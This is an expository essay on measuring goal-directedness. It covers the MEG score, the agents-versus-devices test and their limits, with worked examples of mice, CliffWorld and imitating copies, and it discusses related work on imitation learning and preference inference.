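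The MEG score depends heavily on the choice of targets. Adding candidate goals can never lower it, because MEG, unlike the Bayesian test, doesn't spread a prior over them. If the candidates include utilities over the system's own actions, any deterministic policy can look maximally goal-directed. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for the goal, not as evidence that the goal is absent.

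Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and they doubt that anyone can separate such goals in general without precise definitions. In the corridor, all of these goals predict the same turns and get the same score. Telling them apart would require other situations, such as one where another food replaces the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues already accept much of this by making the score relative to a choice of variables. But once an observer states that choice, others can repeat the calculation.

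Suppose everything the system does now affects next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state. An observer can then convert any utility function over next week's outcome into one over tomorrow's state by giving each state the average utility it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the system's MEG for tomorrow's state, taken over all utility functions, must be at least as high as its MEG for next week's outcome. This limits how far ahead an observer has to look. MacDermott and colleagues call intermediate goals like tomorrow's state pseudo-terminal, because from the outside they look like goals in their own right.

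In larger tasks, nobody can list all the utility functions, so the researchers use a neural network that assigns a utility to each state, and adjust its settings along with β. Roughly, each adjustment raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. With a network, the accuracy can have many local maxima, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. The utility function it finds still belongs to the class, so its score is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

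### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a standard grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right corner, and the squares between the two corners are cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. Each step gives a reward of +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

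In one experiment, the team enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, running along the top row and down the last column, and scored a policy that was optimal for each version. The known-utility score uses the actual rewards. The unknown-utility score uses a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to search for a utility function over squares, and the table gives its mean over several runs. (In a separate experiment, both scores fell towards zero as the team made the policy more random.)

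| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Every policy in the table is optimal for its own goal, but the known-utility score for the four-square goal is half that for the single square. The score is lower because more policies do well when the goal is larger, which makes doing well weaker evidence of aiming at it. As a simpler example, suppose there is no wind and a system makes ten moves, choosing from four directions each time. If only one route is optimal, taking it scores 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats. If 100 routes are optimal, the best-fitting model spreads its probability evenly over them, and the score falls by ln 100 to 9.3 nats.

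The known-utility score generally falls, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the fourth square is added. MacDermott and colleagues describe the general decrease and don't comment on this rise. It may happen because a nearer goal square can make one route clearly best where several used to tie.

The unknown-utility score stays high because the network can learn a utility function that differs from the actual rewards. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the full reward does. Similarly, if someone could buy milk at any of four shops but always goes to the closest, assuming they want to reach that shop predicts their route better than assuming they want milk, even if milk is all they want. The unknown-utility version therefore identifies the goal that best predicts the behaviour,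 which can be narrower than the goal that produced it.

The row for one goal square shows that the lower bound can be loose. The search averaged 34.3, while the actual reward scores 37.8. A good enough search would have reached at least 37.8, provided that the network can represent the actual reward, which shouldn't be hard for a table of 40 numbers.

### Estimating the score from recordings

So far the observer has known the system's policy, but with a real animal they would have only recordings. MacDermott and colleagues say that replacing the expectation in the formula with an average over recorded trajectories gives an unbiased and consistent estimate of MEG. The estimate is consistent for a known utility function, meaning that it approaches the true value as the recordings accumulate. An unbiased estimate would also be right on average for any number of recordings, but this one isn't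 if the observer fits β to the same recordings.

The observer chooses the β that best fits the sample, so it fits the sample at least as well as the true best β does, and usually better. Consider a mouse that turns at random and so has a true MEG of zero. If it went towards the cheese in six of ten runs, the observer would fit a slight preference for cheese and report 0.02 nats. If it went towards the cheese in four, the observer would fit a slight aversion and again report 0.02 nats. The estimate can't go below zero to balance these errors, and it averages 0.05 nats over all possible sets of ten runs.

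For the 0.8 mouse, the estimate from ten runs averages 0.25 nats, but the true value is 0.19. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a proof that an entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average, by about (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) for *K* possible outcomes and *N* observations. Here MEG is ln 2 minus such an entropy, so the estimate is too high by about 1/(2*N*), or 0.05 nats for ten runs and 0.005 for a hundred. The error could be much larger when the observer fits a whole network of utilities to a few recordings.

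This could distort a comparison between a mouse and a program that copies it. If an experimenter had ten recordings of the mouse and a million simulated runs of the program, the mouse would on average appear more goal-directed even if the two had identical policies. Using equal numbers of runs would remove the average difference, but not the error in each score.

Another method is to fit β on half of the recordings and calculate the score on the other half. That estimate is too low on average, because a β fitted on other data can't score higher than the best β, so the true score lies between the two methods' averages. If the mouse never misses in the first half, though, the fitted β is infinite, and a single miss in the second half makes the score minus infinity. When the utility is unknown, a poor search makes the score too low while fitting to the sample makes it too high, so the result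 is no longer a reliable lower bound. The CliffWorld figures avoid the sampling problem because the team computed them from known policies.

### MEG since 2024

MacDermott and colleagues presented these results in December 2024. They ran the experiments on a personal laptop and warned that the calculation may be intractable in tasks with many dimensions. Later papers have discussed and criticised MEG, but the prominent ones measure goal-directedness in other ways.

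*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of MEG's original authors, objects that MEG and similar measures often equate goal-directedness with task performance, which may depend more on ability than on effort. This criticism is correct for a known utility in an MDP, where the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility. It applies less well to the unknown-utility version, which can give a high score to a system that fails at its assigned task but consistently pursues something else.

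The newer alternative to MEG divides the system's advantage over chance by the advantage it would have if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. Suppose two mice both reach the cheese with probability 0.8, but one has a perfect nose and the other has a nose too weak for it to do any better. Both have a MEG of 0.19, but on the newer measure the mouse with the perfect nose scores 0.6 and the one with the weak nose scores 1.

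Using this measure requires finding out what the system can do. Everitt and colleagues did this by testing language models separately on parts of a block-building task. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities. These models often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites MEG but compares a language model's moves in a grid directly with optimal ones, and also examines the model's internal activity. One of the grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached its goal in 98.9 percent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Known-utility MEG for reaching the goal would treat those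 detours as random error. Unknown-utility MEG could assign value to the key itself, and so might reveal a tendency to seek the key that the stated goal doesn't account for.

Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether MEG works for more than one agent. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese, and each chooses its move while taking the other's into account. A causal model of the kind MEG uses can't contain such a loop, and the methods that can handle one become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. If one mouse's policy is fixed, an observer can treat that mouse as part of the environment and score the other as usual, but the score then applies only to encounters with that rival.

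## Must an exact copy get its demonstrator's score?

An exact copy must get the same MEG as its demonstrator if the observer scores both in the same environment and under the same assumptions. The agents-versus-devices test guarantees equal scores only when the two systems leave identical records, and two runs of a random policy seldom do. Both results follow from the definitions. No published experiment seems to have scored both a trained copy and its demonstrator.

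### Why MEG can't separate them

In the formula for MEG, the system's policy π appears only in the average E_π. The soft-optimal models depend on the utility function, the environment and the available actions, so an observer could calculate all of them before meeting the mouse or the program. Written out in full, the advantage of one model *m* over chance is

Σ *P*ₜ(*s*,*a*) [ ln *m*ₜ(*a*|*s*) − ln(1/*A*) ],

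where *P*ₜ(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the system is in situation *s* at step *t* and takes action *a* there. The sum covers every step, situation and action, and only *P*ₜ depends on the system.

An exact copy has the same *P*ₜ as its demonstrator at every step. Both systems start from the same range of situations and give the same probabilities to the actions there, so they agree at step 1. The environment then gives both the same probabilities for the next situation, so they agree at step 2 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Every model, including the best one, therefore predicts the copy exactly as well as it predicts the demonstrator. If the goal is unknown, the observer also takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. Each function gives both systems the same score, so their highest scores are also the same.

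Imitation learning researchers often add these probabilities up over all steps, with later steps counting for less, and call the result the **occupancy measure**. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat imitation as matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure. They show that a policy's expected costs and its causal entropy depend on the policy only through this measure. They also say that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which you can recover by dividing the frequency of each situation-action pair by the frequency of the situation. But in a situation that the system never reaches, this means dividing zero by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, state the result more carefully: two policies with the same occupancy measure reach the same situations and act alike there, but may differ elsewhere.

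The mouse and the program can get the same score even if they would behave differently in situations they never reach. Suppose the corridor has a side passage that neither ever enters. If someone put them in it, the mouse would walk back out and the program would turn in circles. This difference doesn't affect the scores, because the formula multiplies it by *P*ₜ, which is zero for every situation in the passage.

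This also means that an observer can estimate an exact copy's score without training the copy. MacDermott and colleagues replace E_π with an average over recorded trajectories, so recordings of the demonstrator give an estimate for both the demonstrator and any exact copy. Arghal and colleagues similarly estimated a language model's policy in a grid by counting how often it made each move across all its runs. As always with MEG, the observer also needs access to the environment.

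A copy and its demonstrator can have the same true score and still get different computed scores. For the one-square goal in CliffWorld, repeated searches for an unknown utility function gave scores with a spread of 2.6 nats, although the policy was the same each time. A gap of two nats between a mouse and its copy could therefore come entirely from the search.

### One record at a time

The agents-versus-devices test takes a single trajectory as input. The observer fixes the goals, the devices and all their weights beforehand, so *G* and *D* depend only on the recorded inputs and outputs. Two systems that leave the same record therefore get the same probability, even if their policies differ. In the grid experiments of Orseau and colleagues, the experimenter chose the triangle's moves, and the straight route to the magenta balloon got a probability of 0.999. A tape that played back the same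 moves in the same grid would also get 0.999.

A random policy gives a different record nearly every time. Suppose the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 makes ten runs, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right. An exact copy given the same ten smells would make the same ten turns only about 2 percent of the time. The table applies the test's formulas to this invented mouse, with cheese as the only candidate goal and devices that respond to the smell.

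| Successes on the two sides, out of five each | Share of all ten-run records | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 11% | 0.77 |
| 5 and 4 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 4 and 4 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 4 and 3 | 17% | 0.58 |
| 5 and 3 | 13% | 0.42 |
| 5 and 2 | 3% | 0.21 |
| All others | 12% | 0.01 to 0.77 |

Uneven records favour "device" because a device can have a separate probability for each side, while a goal doesn't explain why the mouse does better on one of them. About 22 percent of the records score below one half. If one record came from the mouse and another from its exact copy, one would score above one half and the other below it about a third of the time.

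The mouse and the copy have the same distribution of scores. Both average 0.58 over many records, and their scores fall below one half equally often. A fair comparison would therefore use each one's average over many records.

When the demonstrator has a memory, an exact copy must meet a further condition for the agents-versus-devices test, because a "situation" then has to include everything that has happened so far. Suppose a mouse goes away from the cheese on every fifth run and to it on the others, while a program goes away at random one time in five. Over many runs, each combination of smell and turn is equally common for both, so an observer who treats each run as a separate decision gives both a MEG of 0.19. But over a long record, a device that can count to five would predict the mouse perfectly and the program badly, so the program isn't an exact copy for this test.

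### Four senses of "identical"

People who say that two systems behave identically may mean quite different things, and the scores don't all need the strongest of them.

| What is identical | Example | MEG | Agents-versus-devices test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The program makes the same ten turns as the mouse, after the same ten smells | Same estimate from that record; true scores may differ | Same probability |
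| Behaviour in every situation that either reaches | The program matches the mouse's probabilities everywhere in the main corridor | Same | Same distribution over many records |
| Behaviour in all situations | The program also matches the mouse in the side passage | Same | Same distribution |
| Behaviour in all altered environments | The program still matches after someone moves the walls or replaces the cheese | Same in each environment | Same distribution in each |

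To guarantee equal scores, MEG requires the two systems to have the same policy in the situations they reach, while the agents-versus-devices test requires one exactly identical run. A single run is weak evidence about policies, however. The mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 has an 11 percent chance of doing so in ten runs out of ten, which would give it the same record as a mouse that never fails. From those ten runs, an observer would estimate a MEG of 0.69 for both, but the first mouse's true score is 0.19.

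Some theories of goals start from much more than a record. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) assumes that the observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. It represents the system as a transducer, a mathematical object that contains these responses and nothing about the system's internals. A copy that matches its demonstrator in all these responses has the same transducer, so any goals and beliefs that fit one also fit the other. But the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), defines what a system does next only after outputs that it has some chance of producing. If a mouse never turns into the side passage, its transducer doesn't include what it would do after turning into it.

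This gap matters beyond the two scores. Bergerault and colleagues, who study imitation learning in games, describe a game in which the learners match the experts' occupancy measure exactly but are still easy to exploit. One player can gain by deviating to take the others into states that the demonstrations never reached, and the possible gain grows in proportion to the length of the game. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a milder case, in which several imitators of one expert start from a state the expert never visits. All of them try to get back to familiar states, but a policy designed to match the expert's occupancy measure does so differently from policies based on inferred rewards.

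If two systems respond the same way after every possible sequence of inputs and outputs, moving the walls can't make them behave differently, because it only changes which sequences occur. Their behavior could still differ if a change affected one of them in another way, for example if the mouse noticed a new smell that the program has no sensor for, or if somebody retrained the program.

To get the same score as its demonstrator, a copy might have to match it in more ways under the measure Everitt and colleagues propose than under MEG, because their measure also depends on separate tests of a system's abilities. A program could match the mouse perfectly in the corridor but do better or worse than the mouse in those tests, and then the two would get different scores.

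### What the observer has to hold fixed

The equality also depends on scoring both systems the same way. The first row of the next table uses the 0.8 mouse and a typical record, in which it went to the cheese four times out of five on each side. Each later row changes one assumption but keeps the mouse's policy and success rate the same. If an observer made that change for the copy but not for the mouse, the two systems' scores would differ. These are worked examples, not published results.

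| Change | MEG (nats) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| The smell no longer counts as an observation | 0 | 0.85 |
| "Stay put" joins the list of possible actions | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| The cheese is always on the left | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| The goal is "end up on the left" | 0 | 0.25 |
| The observer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against "agent" | 0.19 | 0.002 |

**Observations.** Without the smell, no policy in the causal model gets the cheese more than half the time, so assuming the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, and MEG is zero. The other test withholds the smell from the devices only, much as the grid experiment withheld the triangle's position from them. No device can then account for the mouse turning left on some runs and right on others, so "agent" looks more likely.

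The score can depend on which actions the observer lists as possible. Neither the mouse nor the program ever stays put. If the observer lists staying put as an option anyway, a random system would reach the cheese only a third of the time, so reaching it 80 percent of the time becomes more impressive. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may change in this way when the observer describes decisions in finer detail.

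An exact copy can score differently from its demonstrator if its environment is different. When the cheese is always on the left, "go left with probability 0.8" predicts the mouse's record exactly as well as "wants cheese" does, so the agents-versus-devices test can't distinguish them. MEG stays at 0.19 because this mouse is equally likely to reach the cheese on either side. The lopsided mouse, which always succeeds on the left and succeeds with probability 0.6 on the right, also scores 0.19 when the cheese is on each side equally often. An exact copy of it would score 0.69 in a building where the cheese is always on the left, and 0.02 where it is always on the right.

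Matching has to hold within each environment separately. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) points out that a learner trained in several environments with different dynamics can match the pooled occupancy measure without recovering the expert's policy.

**Target variables.** The 0.8 mouse ends up on the left half the time, as a random mouse would, so MEG gives no evidence that it cares about the left. A robot that follows instructions is a clearer example. Suppose it always goes to whichever end its owner names, and the owner names each end equally often. If the only target is where the robot ends up, its MEG is zero. If the targets also include the instruction, "do as I was told" becomes a possible goal, and the robot gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say more generally that an observer must include the instruction to fully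 appreciate the goal-directedness of such systems.

**Prior.** MEG has no prior, but the agents-versus-devices test does, and an observer might be tempted to use that prior to bring a system's origin back into the assessment. The straight run to the magenta balloon multiplied the odds of "agent" by 944. If an observer initially thought that a program trained on recordings was a thousand times more likely to be a device than an agent, that run would raise the probability of "agent" to only 0.49.

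This doesn't seem like a good use of the prior. In the test, "agent" and "device" are two ways to generate predictions about outputs. An observer who is certain that the program and the mouse have the same policy has no reason to expect different outputs from them, or to weight the two kinds of prediction differently for the program than for the mouse. If the lower prior reflects a belief about what is inside the program, the result is no longer a probability "based only on its behaviour".

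### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency always requires choices like these, which they call a reference frame. The observer must choose four things: the boundary around the system, the causal variables that settle whether the system is the source of its own actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The observer needs the principle because any system with outputs fits some goal, as the lectern does.

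The boundary determines the lists of observations and actions, and the target variables and the prior are part of the principle for goals. Unlike these, the deployment environment is a fact about where the system is, rather than a choice about how to describe it.

An observer can sometimes draw an agent's boundary in more than one place. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. In another example, a neural network uses a random-number generator, which an observer could put on either side of the boundary. Suppose our program goes to the cheese unless its generator produces a one, which happens one time in five. If the generator is inside the boundary, the program has the mouse's policy, and the typical record gives "agent" a probability of 0.65. If the generator is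 outside, its number becomes an input. When the devices can tell whether that number was a one, they predict the two failures from it, and the probability of "agent" drops to 0.17. MEG for getting the cheese is 0.19 either way, because the program gets the cheese equally often. However, if the observer also makes the number a target variable, "get the cheese unless a one comes up" is a possible goal, and MEG rises to 0.69.

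Abel and colleagues accept that it is natural to object that moving the boundary just picks out a different system, so the answer should be expected to change. They reply that the other three parts of the frame would still make agency relative. They call their argument philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

A copy and its demonstrator still get the same score in any frame that treats both as closed boxes with the same inputs and outputs. Switching between such frames can change the scores, but they stay equal. This is a mathematical fact, and it holds even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness isn't an objective quantity. The equality doesn't cover frames that fit only one of the systems. For example, a boundary around a program's random-number generator or the last few layers of a network has no obvious counterpart in a mouse.

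### Equal scores without equal behaviour

Two policies can get the same score without one being a copy of the other. Suppose a program watches the mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and reverses its policy, going away from the cheese with probability 0.8. MEG treats opposite utilities alike, so both score 0.19, and only its signed variant distinguishes them. The agents-versus-devices test doesn't distinguish them either. A record with two successes in ten, one on each side, gives 0.65, the same as a record with eight successes.

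This symmetry depends on having a single choice between two actions. With a sequence of choices, the opposite system may end up somewhere else. Suppose a mouse first chooses between a room and a yard, then turns left or right, and the cheese is on the left in the room. A mouse that always goes into the room and turns left follows the only successful route out of four, and scores ln 4, or 1.39. Its opposite goes into the yard, so it follows one of the three routes that miss the cheese, and scores ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29. The mouse's visible behaviour doesn't define what its opposite should do in the yard, because the mouse never goes there.

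Two systems can also visit each state equally often while acting differently. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learners that see only the states an expert passes through, says that matching how often the expert visits each state doesn't generally reproduce the expert's behaviour. Bergerault and colleagues prove this with a cooperative two-player game that has three states. The expert pair and the learned pair choose different joint actions in every state, yet both pairs spend a third of their time in each. The expert pair earns an average of 2/3 per step and the learned pair loses 1, because the rewards depend on how the players move between states.

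If an observer treated each pair as a single system and used the three states as the target variables, both pairs would get the same MEG score. Every utility function over those states has the same expected value for both pairs, and in an MDP the score depends on the policy only through those expected values. The scores could differ only if the targets also included the moves between states.

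## Does the score credit a copy with the demonstrator's goal or with copying?

An observer who scores a copy can suppose that it wants what its demonstrator wants, or that it wants to do whatever its demonstrator does. Both goals can be expressed as utility functions, and both measures allow either goal unless the observer excludes it. Which goal the score credits to the copy depends on which goals the observer allows, and sometimes on the demonstrator's mistakes.

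### Goals that fit any behaviour

Some utility functions fit a system only because an observer wrote them to fit. Suppose a robot always turns left at one corner and right at the next. If a utility function gives 1 for each of those turns and 0 for any other, the robot maximizes it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. In the corridor, the utility must be able to depend on the smell as well as the turn, because a mouse that always finds the cheese goes left only half the time.

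Random policies get a perfect fit too, although their scores are lower. If each action in each situation has a utility equal to ln π(*a*|*s*), the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, then with β at 1 the soft-optimal policy is the system's own policy, and no model can predict the system better. With this utility, MEG measures how predictable the system is. The lopsided mouse scores 0.36, compared with 0.19 for getting cheese, and the mouse that always turns left scores 0.69, compared with zero.

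This is why MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little, since the text consists of the model's actions. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and always outputs the likeliest one. It would score 100 × ln 50,000, or 1,082 nats, for a hundred pieces, whether they formed a burglary plan or repeated one word. Scoring the model against a goal outside the text is more informative. Everitt and colleagues specify a block-building task, and Arghal and colleagues specify a square to reach. Because the square was known, Arghal's team could see that the model chose good moves less often the further it was from the goal, with a roughly linear fall over the first 20 steps.

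MacDermott and colleagues name two remedies for trivial fits and use one of them, leaving the system's actions out of the target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, a mouse that always turns left scores zero again.

This works less well when outcomes reveal the actions. The end of the corridor where the mouse finishes shows which way it turned, so if the targets are that end and the smell, the utility over its own actions can be rewritten as a utility over the targets. Utilities over states also leave a lot of freedom to fit a policy in larger worlds. In CliffWorld, a policy with an error rate of 0.1 scored 2.4 nats for the actual reward but 26.1 when the search covered all utilities over the squares. The cliff may explain much of this gap. A system pursuing the actual reward would be especially careful to avoid the cliff, but random errors are just as likely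 near it as elsewhere, so a utility function without the cliff penalty can fit them better.

The other remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions. In the earlier example, ten moves along the only optimal route score 13.9 nats. Suppose the grid has 40 squares. "Reach the goal square" and "make these ten moves" predict the route equally well. Naming one of 40 squares takes ln 40, or 3.7 nats, and subtracting that from the score leaves 10.2. Listing the ten moves takes 13.9 nats, which leaves zero. Orseau and colleagues consider weights of 2^(−ℓ) for goals, which have this effect.

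Neither remedy rules out the goal "match the demonstrator". It is about as short as "get the cheese", and an observer can define it by an outcome, namely whether the two systems end up in the same place.

### A copier that watches

Suppose the first mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A second mouse stands behind it, sees which way it goes and always goes the same way, although the second mouse can smell the cheese for itself. This live copier isn't an exact copy in the sense of the previous section, because its situation includes the first mouse's move, so their scores may differ.

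The copier's MEG is 0.19 for the goal of reaching the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of matching the first mouse. A system that wanted cheese and could smell it would ignore the first mouse. The best model of the copier as such a system goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, because that is how often the copier reaches it. A system that wanted to match the first mouse would follow it every time, as the copier does. The table gives this case and five others, all of which are worked examples rather than published results.

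| System | MEG for "get the cheese" | MEG for "match the demonstrator" |
|---|---|---|
| Live copier that can smell the cheese | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| The same copier behind a flawless demonstrator | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Live copier that can't smell the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trained copy of the 0.8 mouse | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Trained copy of the lopsided mouse | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| The 0.8 mouse with a live copier behind it | 0.19 | 0 |

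In the first row, the demonstrator's mistakes reveal that the copier is copying. Over ten runs with two mistakes, "match" predicts every move with certainty, while "cheese" loses 5.0 nats, so an observer who already knew β would have odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of matching. Each repeated mistake contributes 1.61 nats and each repeated success only 0.22, so the two mistakes supply nearly two thirds of the evidence. If the observer takes the highest score over both goals, the copier also looks much more goal-directed than the mouse it follows, scoring 0.69 to the mouse's 0.19.

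If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, an observer has none to look for in the copy. Every move that matches the demonstrator's also leads to the cheese, so the goal of copying the demonstrator and the goal of reaching the cheese predict the same behaviour.

Repeated mistakes don't help in the third row either. If the second mouse can't smell the cheese, the first mouse is its only clue. Following the first mouse gets the cheese four times out of five, which is better than any other policy. The copier therefore gets the maximum score for wanting cheese even though it repeats every mistake. Similarly, a stranger in a station might follow the crowd to find the exit.

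Two mice can also make the same mistakes without either copying the other. If a draught sometimes carries the smell to the wrong end, two mice that both follow the smell will go wrong on the same runs. An observer who doesn't know about the draught might conclude that one mouse was following the other.

The trained copy no longer sees the demonstrator, so its wrong turns coincide with the demonstrator's only by chance. If the demonstrator ran again with the cheese in the same place, the two would go the same way only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system trying to match an unseen demonstrator would do better by always going towards the cheese, which would match it 80 percent of the time. Going towards the cheese is therefore the best choice under both "match" and "cheese", and the copy's wrong turns count as errors under both, so it gets the same score for each.

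The lopsided mouse never fails on the left and fails four times in ten on the right. Under the goal "match the demonstrator", failing on the left is a serious error and failing on the right is a minor one, so this goal fits the copy better than "cheese" does. The copy scores higher for matching, at 0.34, but the lopsided mouse necessarily gets the same score for matching another run of its own, because it and the copy have the same policy. The higher score reflects their shared pattern of mistakes, so it isn't evidence of copying.

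The last row shows that MEG scores can sometimes reveal which mouse is copying. The second mouse does whatever the first does, so the first can't affect whether they match and scores zero for matching. But the observer has to supply the direction of copying by drawing an arrow in the causal model from the first mouse's move to the second's. Reversing the arrow would give the first mouse the credit for matching.

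### A device that repeats the recording

In the agents-versus-devices test, copying can appear as a device instead of a goal. In the run that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the goals score 11.31 nats and the simple devices 18.16. Suppose the observer also has a library of 1,024 recordings of earlier runs, one of which contains exactly these moves. "Repeat that recording" is then a device that takes 10 bits to specify, since it picks one recording out of 1,024. Its prior weight is 2^(−10), and it predicts every move with certainty, so it scores 10 × ln 2, or 6.93 nats.

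The new device outscores the goals by 4.38 nats. Adding it shifts the odds from 944 to 1 in favour of "agent" to about 80 to 1 in favour of "device", a probability of 0.99. The two explanations would score equally if the device took about 16 bits to specify (11.31/ln 2), which corresponds to a library of roughly 80,000 recordings.

These figures assume that the observer already has the recording. Otherwise the device has to store the moves, at 2 bits for each choice among four directions. The agent's figure of 11.31 nats fits a run of at least 19 steps, so the moves would take 38 bits or more. This is far above the break-even point, so "agent" stays at 0.999.

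The comparison also slightly favors the device over the goals, because the test allows a goal-pursuer to make errors but not the device. If the device may depart from the recording at an unknown rate, its log-likelihood for a perfect repetition of 19 steps drops by a further ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the probability of "device" falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

Copying is much easier to recognise when the demonstrator is clumsy. The goals score 72.04 nats on the triangle's wandering 66-step run to the blue balloon. A device that repeats a recording of that run, with the same 10 bits and the same allowance for errors, scores 11.1. As with the mice, a pointless detour is hard to explain by a goal, but a recording predicts it as easily as any other move. Storing the 66 moves from scratch would take 132 bits, or 91.5 nats, which is still worse than the goals' score.

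A trained copy with a random policy doesn't repeat any single recording, so this device soon fails on it. The observer could instead use a device based on the demonstrator's frequencies, such as "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8". But knowing the error rate in advance saves only 1.2 nats on the typical ten-run record and 2.3 over a hundred runs in the same proportions. A prior penalty of a few bits would cancel that saving.

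### Who copied whom?

The first triangle's recording predicts the second triangle, but that is a questionable reason to call the second a device, because the second's recording predicts the first equally well. If the observer had filed the second run in the library and then tested the first, the same arithmetic would have given the first triangle a 0.99 probability of being a device. The observer can tell from the likelihoods that the two records match, but not which came from the other or whether both came from a third.

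The problem arises because the observer's background knowledge includes the recording. When one system watches the other live, the test does show which is copying, because a device can use only the history so far. The copier can use the device "do what you just saw" because it has just seen the demonstrator move, while the demonstrator's history doesn't yet contain the copier's move. With a tape or a trained copy, neither system receives the other's moves as input, so identifying the copy takes other evidence. Dates on the recordings would help, as would an experiment that changes the demonstrator's goal.

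The observer can also predict both records together. Predicting them as the work of two independent goal-pursuers takes 2 × 11.31, or 22.6 nats. A goal-pursuer and a repeater take 11.31 + 6.93, or 18.2, and a simple device and a repeater take 25.1. The best of these explanations uses the balloon goal once, to account for the route, and copying to account for the route's second appearance. That seems sensible, but the explanation fits equally well if the goal-pursuer and the repeater swap roles.

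More data of the same kind can't settle this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, one may start out less likely than the other, but their relative probability never changes. The essay then extends the point to preferences, for which there was already a formal result about the same difficulty.

### Many goals for one behaviour

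Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour without knowing how rational the system is. They split a system into a reward function (their term for a utility function over situations and actions) and a **planner** (any rule that turns a reward function into a policy). A planner and reward function are compatible with a system if together they produce its policy. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation adds nothing.

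Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy, so it can be paired with any reward. The table lists the three degenerate planner-reward pairs they construct, followed by an ordinary description and its opposite.

| Planner | Reward function | In plain words |
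|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the policy | Zero everywhere | It repeats the recording and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | It wants to match |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | It hates matching and always does what it hates |
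| Seeks reward, with some errors | Getting the cheese | It wants the cheese and is a bit clumsy |
| Avoids reward, with some errors | Missing the cheese | It wants to miss the cheese and is very bad at it |

The first two rows closely resemble the device and the utility function that describe copying, but they contain no demonstrator. They fit a mouse that has never copied anything and a copy of that mouse equally well.

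The last two rows can seem more plausible in a real case. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

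Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest pair doesn't eliminate the degenerate ones. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can produce the simplest compatible pair, run it to get the policy, and then turn the policy into one of the pairs in the first three rows. That last step adds only a few instructions, which take few bits in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple. Penalizing computing time doesn't change this much, because running the policy directly is fast.

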